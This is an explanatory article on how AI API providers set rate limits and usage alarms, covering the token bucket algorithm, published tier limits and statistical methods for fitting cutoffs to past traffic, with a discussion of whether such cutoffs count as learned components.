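# Rate limits and usage alarms for AI APIs whose cutoffs are fitted to past traffic

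## How AI providers limit and watch API use

Companies that run large AI models sell access to them through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a request to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the output. Providers control this traffic with rate limits and usage alarms. A rate limit caps the number of requests or the amount of text a customer may send per unit of time, and the provider refuses anything above the cap. A usage alarm flags an account for review, restriction or suspension when its activity looks abusive.

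Each such rule has a cutoff, a number above which it acts. Some cutoffs are stipulated, meaning they come from a law, a contract, server capacity or somebody's judgement. Others are fitted, meaning the provider computes them from past data, or tries several values on past data and keeps the one that performs best. Because a fitted cutoff is based on past traffic, it can work poorly when traffic changes.

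### Tokens, organisations and projects

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, often a short word or part of a longer one. A request with a hundred thousand tokens takes far more computation than a request with ten, so providers count tokens as well as requests.

An account is a customer's registration with the provider, which tracks and bills usage by account and can cut off an account's access. For API limits at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the account is the organisation, which may include many staff members and software products. An organisation can divide its work into smaller units, called projects at OpenAI and workspaces at Anthropic, for instance one for a live product and one for testing. The customer's application often has end users, who do not deal with the provider themselves.

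OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that the company's rate limits can apply to organisations and projects and are not allowances for individual users. If ten thousand people use an application that runs through one organisation, they share one allowance, and a few heavy users can exhaust it for the rest. Customers can partly guard against this by limiting individual workspaces. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives the example of an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute that caps one workspace at 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

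### Rate limits, spending caps, tiers and alarms

Four controls are easy to run together, partly because a customer's program may see the same error from two of them.

| Control | What it measures | Main purpose | What happens when a customer crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per minute or per day | Capacity and fairness, with some protection against abuse | The API refuses requests until the allowance recovers |
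| Quota or spending cap | Usage or money spent in a month | Cost | The API refuses requests until the next month, or until someone raises the cap |
| Usage tier | Purchases, or usage history and standing | Sorting customers by how much the provider will let them use | The customer's limits go up |
| Usage alarm | Behaviour that may indicate abuse | Abuse | The provider warns the customer, reviews the account or restricts access |

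Providers return the same error, HTTP status 429, which is the web's standard code for "too many requests". At OpenAI, a 429 can mean that the customer has hit a rate limit, has no prepaid credit left, or has reached a monthly limit. Waiting a few seconds fixes the error only if the cause is the rate limit.

OpenAI also assigns each organisation a monthly usage limit, and the customer can add lower limits of its own. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer can choose a spend alert, which only sends a notification, or a hard limit, which makes requests fail. Recorded spending can end slightly above a hard limit because enforcement takes time to spread through the system. A spend alert is not a usage alarm in the sense used here, since the customer sets it to watch its own costs.

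The purposes overlap more than a table can show. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for having rate limits: protecting against abuse, giving everyone fair access, and controlling the total load on the servers. Its example of abuse is a malicious actor who floods the API with requests. A rate limit deals with that, but it does nothing about a customer who sends harmful requests at an ordinary pace, because it counts requests and tokens without regard to their content.

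### The token bucket

Anthropic states that its API enforces rate limits with the token bucket algorithm, a standard method in computer networking. The "tokens" in the algorithm's name are permissions to send, not language-model tokens, and calling them "permits" avoids the confusion. OpenAI does not name its algorithm in its rate-limit guide.

The algorithm needs two numbers, a refill rate r and a capacity b, and works as follows.

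1. For each limit, the system tracks how many permits are in the customer's bucket. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. New permits flow in continuously at rate r. Once the bucket holds b permits, any further ones are lost, so a customer who stays idle for a week cannot save up more than b.
3. When a request arrives, the system checks whether the bucket holds enough permits. For a limit on requests, each request needs one permit. For a limit on language-model tokens, it needs one permit per token.
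4. If there are enough, the system removes them and lets the request through. If there are too few, it refuses the request and leaves the bucket as it was.

These steps put a firm ceiling on traffic. Take a limit on requests and any period of length T. At the start of the period the bucket holds at most b permits, and at most rT more flow in before the end. Every request that passes removes one permit, and the bucket can never go below zero. So the number of requests N that pass obeys

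N ≤ rT + b.

A customer can reach this ceiling by starting with a full bucket, using all of it at once and then using each new permit as it arrives. Dividing the ceiling by T gives an average rate of at most r + b/T, so the capacity b can raise the average a lot over a few seconds but hardly changes it over a day.

Suppose a provider sets a limit of 50 requests a minute with a burst capacity of 50. (The example is invented, and the standard limits at both companies are much higher.) A customer can then send up to 50 + 50 = 100 requests in a single minute, twice the nominal limit. Even at this low limit, one customer can send up to 50 × 1,440 + 50 = 72,050 requests in a day (1,440 minutes) without any being refused. The initial burst adds less than a tenth of a percent to that total.

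The obvious alternative is a counter that resets at the start of each minute. A customer could then send 50 requests in the last second of one minute and 50 in the first second of the next, or 100 in two seconds. The token bucket above allows at most 51 in any two seconds, since only one or two new permits arrive in that time. This smoothing helps whoever runs the servers and barely changes the number of requests a customer can send in a day.

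A provider can smooth traffic further by shrinking the bucket. Both companies warn that they may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, which means a bucket capacity of about 1. If a program then sends ten requests at the same instant, nine fail even though the program is far below 60 for the minute. Anthropic does not publish the capacity of its buckets, so outsiders can work out the long-run ceiling from the published limits but not the size of the largest burst. OpenAI's system also departs from step 4 in at least one way, because it counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit. A program that keeps resending a refused request can therefore be refused for longer.

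### The current limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both sort organisations into tiers, and both simplified them in 2026. The table gives the standard figures from their documentation as of November 2026. The OpenAI rows apply to OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra. The Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *Rate limits* and apply to Claude Opus 5.5.

| Tier | How an organisation gets there | Monthly cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
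|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 in total credit purchases | $500 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in total credit purchases | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in total credit purchases | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 input, 400,000 output |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 input, 1,000,000 output |
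| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10,000,000 input, 2,000,000 output |

OpenAI also has a free tier with a monthly limit of $100, open to users in the countries it supports. Promotion through its paid tiers is automatic and depends on purchases alone. Anthropic also moves organisations up automatically, but it looks at their history and standing and does not publish a purchase amount for each step. New organisations there may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. An organisation that wants more can ask for it once it uses at least half of its current limits, as Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* explains, and the largest customers negotiate a Custom tier. (Consumer subscriptions have limits of their own.)

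The token columns are not directly comparable, because the companies count tokens differently. For each request, OpenAI counts either the maximum output length the customer has allowed or an estimate of the request's tokens based on its number of characters, whichever is larger. A customer who allows very long answers and gets short ones therefore uses up allowance on tokens the model never produces. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up any allowance. It also doesn't count cached input, which is input it has stored from an earlier request. If 80 percent of the input comes from the cache, a customer with a limit of 2,000,000 input tokens per minute can process 10,000,000 per minute.

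OpenAI can also limit requests per day, tokens per day, images per minute and, for some models, minutes of audio. The limit the customer reaches first applies. Limits differ by model at both companies, and some related models share a limit.

A small customer's monthly spending cap can be much tighter than its rate limit. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give a launch price of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5, which also has a limit of 2,000,000 input tokens per minute in the Start tier. A customer sending uncached input at that limit would spend $10 a minute on input alone and reach the $500 cap in 50 minutes. Anthropic then pauses access until the first of the next month unless the organisation gets a higher limit.

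Both companies also restrict how quickly traffic may grow. Anthropic calls these restrictions acceleration limits and publishes no figure for them. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that once traffic reaches a million input tokens per minute, the customer should raise it by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to the Grow tier's 40 million would take about two and a half hours. Because the limit depends on each customer's own recent traffic, two organisations in the same tier can send the same volume at the same moment and get different results. OpenAI says the exact point at which the limit applies varies with the model and traffic conditions.

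It is hard to tell from outside whether providers fit their published rate limits to past traffic or stipulate them. Capacity clearly plays a part, since Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes a rise in API limits to new data-centre capacity. Some changes look like routine commercial adjustments. OpenAI's *Changelog* presents the move from five paid tiers to three, on 6 October 2026, as a simplification. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Rate limits* required $1,000 in payments before an organisation could reach the $200,000 monthly limit, and the new scheme requires $500. However, Anthropic writes that it designs its limits to prevent abuse while "minimizing impact on common customer usage patterns", which would be difficult without looking at past usage. Neither company's guide shows how it arrived at its numbers. The safest reading is that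 the limits are mostly stipulated, with some knowledge of how customers behave.

### Usage alarms and their errors

A usage alarm compares a score with its cutoff. The score may be a count of all requests, or of only those that a classifier (a model trained to sort requests by risk) has flagged.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes an alarm that counts high-risk requests to its GPT-5 model. OpenAI sorts requests by level of risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. This alarm has at least two cutoffs, a number of high-risk requests and a number of days, but the description gives a value only for the days. OpenAI also warns in its cybersecurity guidance that it may temporarily revoke access to certain models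 when suspicious activity passes defined levels.

A legitimate customer who hits a rate limit usually waits a few seconds, whereas one who sets off a usage alarm may lose access to a model that their product depends on. OpenAI softens this by distinguishing warnings from suspensions and letting customers request a review of either. Its *Safety best practices* also asks customers to attach a safety identifier, a stable label for each end user, to their requests so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for the whole organisation.

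An alarm can wrongly flag a legitimate account or miss an abusive one. Both errors happen because the two groups' scores overlap. The score might be the number of flagged requests an account sends in a week. Most legitimate accounts score near zero, but a few score much higher, such as security firms whose honest work resembles an attack. Abusive accounts usually score higher, but some score low because they send few requests or hide their purpose well. The alarm flags every account above a cutoff, so raising the cutoff flags fewer legitimate accounts but misses more abusive ones.

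Legitimate accounts to the right of the cutoff line are false alarms, and abusive accounts to its left are missed. With made-up numbers, a cutoff of 20 flagged requests might miss 25 percent of abusive accounts and flag 1 percent of legitimate ones. Raising the cutoff to 40 might miss 60 percent of abusive accounts but flag only 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. No cutoff can eliminate both errors as long as the two curves overlap. Reducing both requires a score that better separates abusive accounts from legitimate ones.

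People often describe a cutoff by its percentile. The 99th percentile of a set of scores is the value that 99 percent of them do not exceed. In the made-up example, 20 is the 99th percentile for legitimate accounts, so the alarm would flag about 100 of 10,000 legitimate accounts with those scores. The percentile determines the share of legitimate accounts flagged in that data, but not how much abuse the alarm misses, which depends on the abusive accounts' scores.

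## How a cutoff is fitted to past traffic

A cutoff is fitted to past traffic if different traffic would have led to a different number; otherwise it is stipulated. For example, Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites for other businesses, lists a default limit of 10 and a default interval of one hour in *Thresholds*, part of its web firewall documentation. The default limit is stipulated, because a new customer gets the same 10 whatever its traffic looks like. If the customer then reads a month of logs, sees that ordinary visitors often reach 40, and raises the limit to 60, the new limit is fitted.

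A cutoff is fitted if different past data would have produced a different number, regardless of whether a person or a program picked it or how often it changes. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in time series, uses the term "static thresholding" for a rule that takes its cutoff from the distribution of scores in the training data. Such a cutoff is fitted even if it never changes after it is set.

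Outsiders often can't answer the question. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Claude Pro and Max subscriptions, and Willison (2025) quotes its estimate that they would apply to less than 5 percent of subscribers "based on current usage". The limits were to start on 28 August, alongside existing five-hour limits, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. Anthropic evidently compared the limits with past usage. But it may have looked for a number that 95 percent of subscribers stayed under, or it may have picked a number on grounds of cost and worked out the share afterwards. Only the first would make the limit fitted. (These are also subscription limits, which are separate from the API limits.)

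### A percentile of past use

The simplest method is to take a percentile. To set a cutoff on requests per hour, a provider picks a past period, counts the requests in each account's busiest hour, sorts the counts from smallest to largest, and uses the value at the chosen position as the cutoff. With 1,000 accounts, a cutoff at the 991st value leaves nine accounts above it, or about 1 percent.

This method assumes that future scores will follow the same distribution as past ones and that the sample has enough accounts near the chosen percentile. The distribution can have any shape.

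The provider also has to decide what to take a percentile of, and the choice can matter a great deal. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to AI models on Alibaba's cloud service. For one of those models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 percent of the requests. A cutoff at the 99th percentile of clients, ranked by total requests, would affect only 24 clients, or 1 percent. But those 24 must have sent at least 74 percent of all requests, since they are the largest of the 29.

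Past traffic also contains abuse, which pushes the percentile up. If 20 of the 1,000 accounts are abusive and have the 20 highest scores, a cutoff at the 991st value has 11 of those 20 accounts at or below it.

A percentile also gives little information about events rarer than those in the sample. A provider with 1,000 accounts that wants to flag one legitimate account in 10,000 has no data at that level. It could set the cutoff just above the largest value it has seen, but the true share of legitimate accounts above that point might be one in 500 or one in 50,000.

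### The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

A provider can instead compute the mean m and the standard deviation s (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean) and set the cutoff at m + ks, often with k = 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 0.13 percent of them will lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. This method is useful because the provider only has to estimate two numbers, and a fairly small sample is enough for both.

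Usage of AI services, however, has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are far more common than in a bell curve. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of traffic on a commercial platform for AI models, with 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. The average was about 19,400 requests per user, but most users sent relatively few and a small number sent very many. Subscriptions show the same pattern. Anthropic's announcement mentioned one user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan.

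The method works poorly on heavy-tailed traffic because the standard deviation depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few huge values can dominate it. Suppose the daily requests of 999 accounts have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The cutoff at three standard deviations above the mean is 160. If one more account sends a million requests in a day, the mean rises to about 1,100, the standard deviation to about 31,600, and the cutoff to about 96,000, while the 99th percentile hardly changes. An ordinary account could then multiply its traffic by 900 without setting off the alarm.

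The Alibaba figures show that this problem is realistic. If 29 of 2,412 clients send 90 percent of requests, the standard deviation of requests per client is at least 8.1 times the mean, even if requests are split evenly among the 29 and evenly among the rest. A cutoff three standard deviations above the mean would then be at least 25 times the mean, which is about 250 times the average for the other 2,383 clients.

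Setting the cutoff at three standard deviations above the mean can also flag too many accounts. Skewed quantities are commonly modeled with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, about 1.8 percent of accounts exceed the cutoff, roughly 13 times the share expected under a normal distribution. A provider can fix this by taking logarithms of the scores before computing the cutoff. Some distributions with heavier tails have infinite variance, so the sample standard deviation does not converge as more data comes in.

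### A separate baseline for each account

Customers differ so much that a provider may prefer to compare each one with its own past traffic. Each function of a website can be treated the same way. *Announcing API Abuse Detection*, a post by Solomon and Vissers about a product from the internet security company Cloudflare, gives the example of a sports site. A visitor's app might normally fetch the latest score 150 times a minute, but 150 sudden attempts to reset a password suggest that somebody is trying to take over accounts. A single cutoff for both would either flag the normal score requests or miss the password attempts.

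Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes an alarm for AI services on Azure that goes off when the volume of requests and responses is inconsistent with a resource's historical usage. The alarm is meant to detect what Microsoft calls wallet attacks, in which somebody uses an AI service excessively to run up the owner's bill. Microsoft explains on its Tech Community site that the prompts in such an attack can look harmless, so content filters may miss it, but a comparison with the application's past behaviour may reveal it.

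A baseline of this kind depends on the account having enough history, on that history being legitimate, and on a legitimate account continuing to behave as before. New accounts lack the history. Microsoft keeps another of its anomaly alarms, for unusual sensitive data in a model's responses, switched off for a period on new resources. If an account abuses the service from its first day, the abuse becomes the baseline. A legitimate account's behavior changes when the customer launches a product or runs a large job. The security company Elastic publishes a rule called *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service* for spotting floods of requests to OpenAI models on Azure. Elastic warns that scheduled batch processing can cause false alarms and suggests making exceptions for known jobs.

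The third assumption seems reasonable for most customers. Xiang and colleagues found that most clients behaved stably and predictably, and that a few of the largest caused most of the bursts. The method is therefore likely to do worst on these few large customers, whose traffic matters most.

Individual baselines can also produce a lot of alarms. If a provider sets each account's cutoff at the 99th percentile of its own daily totals, an ordinary account will cross it on about one day in 100, or three or four times a year. With 10,000 accounts, that makes about 100 false alarms a day.

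### A model of the extreme tail

A provider that wants a very low false-alarm rate must estimate how likely values are that it has rarely or never seen. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues point out in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (2017) that a simple count of past data gives an unprecedented event a probability of zero, which is obviously wrong. They instead use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with rare events, such as a storm that sends waves over a sea dike. Their method, peaks-over-threshold, fits a curve to the largest values and extends it beyond them.

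1. Collect n past scores and choose the target probability q, the share of future scores that should exceed the final cutoff.
2. Choose a fairly high starting value t. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile.
3. Find the N scores above t and subtract t from each. The results are the excesses.
4. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. This is a family of curves with a scale σ and a shape γ. A larger γ means a heavier tail.
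5. Calculate the final cutoff z from

z ≈ t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1).

The justification is a theorem that, for a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough value approximately follow a curve from this family. The provider therefore doesn't need to know the shape of the whole distribution. It still needs the scores to be independent and to come from a distribution that stays the same. (Siffer and colleagues also offer a version for drifting data, which works on the gap between each value and a recent average.)

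The hard part is estimating γ. Suppose n = 1,000, t = 500 requests an hour, N = 20 and σ = 200, and the provider wants to flag one score in 10,000. The formula gives a cutoff of about 2,390 requests an hour if γ = 0.2 and about 5,760 if γ = 0.5. As γ approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 1,560. With only 20 excesses, the standard error of γ is roughly 0.3, so an estimate of 0.2 is consistent with either of the other values, and the cutoff could easily be off by a factor of two.

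Siffer and colleagues tested the method on artificial data from a normal distribution, aiming for a cutoff that one value in 1,000 would exceed. The error in the cutoff was small and shrank as more data arrived, and they generally use about 1,000 values to start. A normal distribution is an easy case because its tail is light. They also tested the method on real network traffic, using 1,000 measurements from one day to set the initial cutoff and running the detector on the next day. Each measurement was the share of packets in a 50-millisecond window that were requests to open a connection, which attackers send in bulk when they scan for weak points. The target was for one window in 10,000 to exceed the cutoff. By flagging all traffic in any window above the cutoff, they caught 86 percent of the attack traffic, with a false-positive rate under 4 percent. The false-positive rate can differ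 from the target because a flagged window can contain innocent traffic as well as an attack.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) is somewhat more cautious. It also starts at the 98th percentile but requires at least 30 scores above it, which takes about 1,500 scores in total. Its target is the top 1 percent, so the fitted curve barely has to extend past the data. The percentile, the minimum and the target were all set in advance rather than fitted. Fitted cutoffs usually involve some choices like these.

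### A search on labelled cases

None of the methods so far requires labels showing which accounts were abusive. If a provider has such labels, for instance because its staff reviewed some past accounts, it can try many cutoffs, count the errors at each one, and keep the one with the best trade-off between missed abuse and false alarms. The best trade-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

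A person can do a rough version of this with a chart. Cloudflare's *New! Rate Limiting analytics and throttling* (2023) describes a tool that shows the request rates of the 50 busiest clients in a chosen period, with a slider for trying different cutoffs. Cloudflare suggests picking a rate from normal traffic and then checking it against a period when the customer knows there was an attack. A good cutoff would block the outliers during the attack and let ordinary traffic through at other times. Labeling whole periods as attack or normal is crude because it doesn't label individual clients, but it provides information about abuse that a percentile of normal use does not.

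The method assumes that the labels are correct and that the labelled cases resemble future ones. Both assumptions are doubtful for abuse. The confirmed cases are mostly those that an earlier alarm or reviewer caught, so a cutoff fitted to them can be good at catching the same kind of abuse but poor at catching other kinds. Labels for API traffic are also hard to get. Solomon and Vissers note that a website can use a challenge to test whether a visitor is human, but legitimate API traffic is automated too, so such a test can't distinguish it from abuse.

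Labelled abuse tends to be scarce. If a cutoff misses 10 of 40 confirmed abusive accounts, the best estimate of its miss rate is 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 41 percent. The provider has also tried many cutoffs and kept the one that did best on these cases, so that cutoff will usually do better on them than it does later. Setting aside some labelled cases and using them only to check the chosen cutoff gives a fairer estimate.

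### Cloudflare's rate-limit recommendations

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for other companies' websites and APIs, has documented a working system that fits cutoffs to traffic and suggests rate limits to its larger customers. The system is a general product for APIs of all kinds, and it isn't evidence of how OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI developer sets its own limits or alarms.

Cloudflare applies the limit to each session, which it recognises by an identifier such as a login token. Many people can share one internet address, for example in an office, so a limit per address can restrict all of them because of one person's activity. A limit per session avoids most of this, and a rise in the number of visitors doesn't by itself push anyone over it.

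According to Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection*, the system counts each session's requests in 10-minute periods over the previous seven days. It uses the distribution of those counts to recommend one limit per session for each operation, such as logging in or resetting a password. The customer also sees the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and a confidence rating. Cloudflare advises customers to use the overall recommendation rather than a single percentile, which may cause false alarms when there are many outliers. The 50th percentile would be far too low a limit, since about half of past counts were above it. The documentation does not give the formula for the overall recommendation.

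The July 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* described a cutoff calculated from the last 24 hours of requests and recalculated throughout the day. An operation also needed at least 50 distinct sessions in at least one 24-hour period during the previous week. The current version requires "sufficient eligible traffic" over seven days and no longer gives a minimum number of sessions.

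Nixon and colleagues found that traffic to AI models was higher on weekdays than at weekends and varied with the time of day. A limit fitted only to Sunday's traffic could therefore be too low for Monday. A seven-day window reduces this risk by including every day of the week, but it responds more slowly than a shorter window when behaviour changes. Cloudflare updates its recommendations as traffic changes, and customers can fetch them automatically, which creates problems discussed later.

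Cloudflare also acknowledges that its percentiles are estimates. Its technical reference for retrieving recommendations, *Operations*, includes fields for the number of sessions and data points behind each recommendation, and for lower and upper bounds on the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. According to the July version of the main page, operations with few sessions and highly variable behaviour would generally get lower confidence.

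### The sampling error of a percentile

A minimum of 50 sessions is very few for estimating a 99th percentile. Suppose each session contributes one value, such as its busiest 10 minutes. Each value has a 99 percent chance of falling below the true 99th percentile. If the values are independent, the chance that all 50 fall below it is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605.

So about 60 percent of the time, even the largest value in the sample is below the true 99th percentile. In those cases, a provider that sets its cutoff at the largest value will flag more than 1 percent of sessions. The provider needs 299 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one value above the true 99th percentile.

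Fitting the cutoff to a larger sample helps, but the improvement is slow. The table shows the share of all accounts that would exceed a cutoff set at a given position in a random sample.

| Accounts in the sample | Position of the cutoff | Average share above it | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Largest value | 2.0% | 0.05% to 7.1% |
| 100 | Largest value | 1.0% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 991st value | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
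| 10,000 | 9,901st value | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

If a provider fits a cutoff to a sample of 1,000 accounts and aims to flag 1 percent, it may flag from about 0.5 to 1.7 percent. If it applies the cutoff to 100,000 accounts, it could flag roughly 500 to 1,700 of them.

These ranges hold for any continuous distribution, heavy-tailed or not, but the tail does affect how much the cutoff itself can vary. For a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, 0.5 percent of accounts exceed about 152, and 1.7 percent exceed about 142. In a heavy-tailed distribution where doubling the number of requests halves the share of accounts above it, the first value would be more than three times the second. Two providers with identical customers could then fit very different limits just because they sampled different accounts.

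The calculation also assumes that the values are independent draws from traffic that hasn't changed. Real samples usually don't meet this assumption. Six consecutive 10-minute periods from one session contain less information than six separate sessions would, because a session that is busy in one period is likely to be busy in the next. Activity can also be correlated across accounts. Nixon and colleagues describe a popular model for which many users became active at about the same time, possibly because the accounts were related. A large number of data points can therefore make a cutoff look more precise than it is.

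### Log mode

A provider can find many of these errors before they hurt anyone by running the rule on live traffic in log mode, which records each request the cutoff would have refused but lets it through. Cloudflare recommends this when its confidence in a limit is low. Its 2023 post suggests more generally that customers log first and switch to blocking or challenging requests once they are satisfied with the result.

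The trial tests the cutoff on traffic that the provider did not use to choose it. If the provider meant to flag 1 percent of sessions but the trial logs flags on 3 percent of a few thousand, the cutoff is too low or traffic has changed. If none of 299 independent legitimate sessions crosses the cutoff, the provider can be 95 percent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1 percent. Someone has to review the flagged sessions to decide which are legitimate. A trial of only a day or two may miss weekend traffic or a customer's monthly batch job.

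How long a trial is worth running depends partly on what the rule will do once it is enforced. When a client exceeds 20 requests a minute, Cloudflare's system can either block it for, say, 10 minutes or throttle it, refusing only enough requests to keep its average at 20 a minute. If the cutoff is slightly too low, throttling does much less damage than blocking.

Log mode is less useful for finding missed abuse, because abusive sessions below the cutoff don't appear in the log of violations. It also lets real abuse through during the trial. Because the rule refuses no requests, users have no reason to change their behaviour, so the trial can't show how they will respond once the provider enforces it.

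## Whether a fitted cutoff is a learned component

A component of a software system is learned if a procedure set its behaviour from data, as when a developer trains a neural network. If a provider sets a limit of 60 requests a minute because that number worked well on last month's traffic, the limit has something in common with a trained classifier, although it is just one number in a settings file and anyone can see what it does. How much they have in common depends on what the provider claims the limit will do.

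### The argument

The case for calling a fitted cutoff learned goes as follows.

1. The provider chose the number because of how it performed on past data.
2. The provider claims that the number will catch abuse and spare legitimate customers, which is a claim about future traffic.
3. Nobody can establish that claim by reading the rule.
4. The developer of a trained classifier is in the same position. The developer chose its parameters by their performance on past data and cannot tell from the parameters how often it will be wrong in use.
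5. So, as far as this claim is concerned, the cutoff is a learned component.

A provider that tries many cutoffs on labelled accounts and keeps the one with the fewest errors is training a decision stump, a machine-learning classifier that compares one measured quantity with one cutoff. Setting the cutoff at a percentile of unlabelled traffic is less like machine learning, but the provider still estimates the number from data.

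A provider could make a more modest claim, such as that the cutoff would have flagged 1 percent of accounts last month. Anyone with the logs can check that by counting. But providers install alarms for future traffic, and forecasts from past traffic can be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of this kind, though it is about the content of answers, not cutoffs. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model generate a new final answer for each, and used the results to predict how often the new model would break content rules. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. OpenAI warns that drift in production traffic can also throw the forecasts off.

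Step 3 carries most of the weight. Write c for the cutoff and S for an account's score. The two error rates are

false-alarm rate = P(S > c, given that the account is legitimate)

miss rate = P(S ≤ c, given that the account is abusive).

Someone who reads the rule learns c and the definition of S, but not the distribution of S in either group, which depends on the customers. A cutoff of 60 requests a minute might flag almost nobody on a service where people type questions by hand, but half the customers on one that processes documents in bulk.

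The argument doesn't apply when a provider can defend its cutoff without traffic data. For example, a person can't type 60 separate questions in a minute, so on a hand-typed service a provider could use that fact to show that a cutoff of 60 a minute spares legitimate users. This defence is rarely available for an API, because legitimate API traffic comes from programs, which have no natural speed limit.

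### Three objections

One objection is that a single visible number hides nothing, whereas a neural network may have billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. It is true that having only one number helps. It limits how much a provider can mislead itself by keeping the cutoff that did best on its sample. By a standard result called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, if a provider measures false-alarm rates on n independent legitimate accounts, then with 95 percent probability the measured rates at all possible cutoffs are within

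√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true ones. That is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 accounts and 1.4 points for 10,000. Guarantees of this type for large neural networks are usually too loose to be useful. However, the inequality assumes that future accounts come from the same distribution as the sample, and seeing the number does nothing to show that they will. A developer can publish every parameter of a neural network too, and readers still won't know its error rate on next month's traffic.

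Anyone can predict what a simple cutoff will do with a given input, so a customer can plan to stay below the limit, support staff can explain a refusal, and an auditor can confirm that sending fewer requests never gets an account flagged. These are good reasons to prefer a simple cutoff to a neural network when the two work about equally well. But knowing how the cutoff treats each input is not enough to predict its error rate, which depends on how many accounts fall on each side of the cutoff and therefore on the traffic it is applied to.

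The strongest objection is that counting all tuning as learning would make the word meaningless, because nearly every number in engineering depends partly on past data. For example, traffic engineers in the United States often set speed limits near the 85th percentile of measured speeds, but it would be odd to call a speed limit a machine-learning model.

The best reply is to apply the word "learned" to claims about the number rather than to the number itself. Driving above the speed limit is an offence whatever the engineers measured, so nothing about that is learned, but the claim that roughly 85 percent of drivers will keep to the limit does depend on the measurements. On this reading the word still excludes a lot, including every claim that follows from the rule alone. It also means that nobody can list a system's learned components without first asking what each one is supposed to achieve.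 This makes a simple inventory harder, but it seems right, because the same number can be completely reliable for one purpose and doubtful for another.

### Two providers with the same limit

Suppose two providers have identical customers and both refuse requests above 60 a minute. Provider A chose 60 because 99 percent of its accounts had stayed at or below it in their busiest minute of the previous month. An engineer at provider B chose 60 because it sounded reasonable. Both systems refuse the same requests, so they have the same error rates, and nobody could tell which provider had used data by testing the running systems.

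Only provider A's rule counts as learned, although provider B's is identical, and the difference is in their justification. Provider A has evidence that the limit will affect about 1 percent of accounts, subject to sampling error, and it knows what would undermine that evidence. Provider B has no evidence for its limit, though it may well be right. If B claims that its limit catches abuse and spares everyone else, it is also making a claim about future traffic that nobody can verify by reading the rule. Guessing the number therefore leaves B with an untested alarm, which it should test in the same way as A, on traffic that played no part in choosing the number.

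The providers will also revise their limits differently. Suppose ordinary use doubles because customers start using AI agents, which send many requests for each task. When provider A repeats its calculation, the 99th percentile is near 120, so A has a reason to raise its limit. Provider B has nothing to recalculate and may wait for complaints. However, provider A's customers, unlike provider B's, have some influence over the next limit through their own traffic.

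If provider A recalculates its cutoff automatically every night, it is running a fitting procedure that outputs 60 today. Its system will behave differently from B's as soon as traffic changes.

### Caps and detectors

A provider can rely on a cutoff as a cap that limits how much each account can use, or as a detector that separates abusive accounts from legitimate ones.

The cap works regardless of the data the provider used to choose the number. With a token bucket, a limit of 60 requests a minute and a burst capacity of 60 allow at most 86,460 requests a day. This bound follows from the algorithm, so it holds for any customer, including those trying to get round it, provided that the provider counts requests correctly and recognises the account. An abuser with several accounts gets a separate cap for each one.

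The detector's error rates depend on the traffic. If a new product makes legitimate customers busier, the false-alarm rate can rise from 1 percent to 10 percent while the bound of 86,460 stays the same.

A cap can provide security if the link between quantity and harm is known. Suppose a website allows at most 240 guesses a day at each customer's login code, which is six random digits that don't change. An attacker has at most a 0.024 percent chance per day of guessing a given customer's code, and this can be calculated without traffic data. Misuse of an AI model often has no such link, because a single answer may be all somebody needs.

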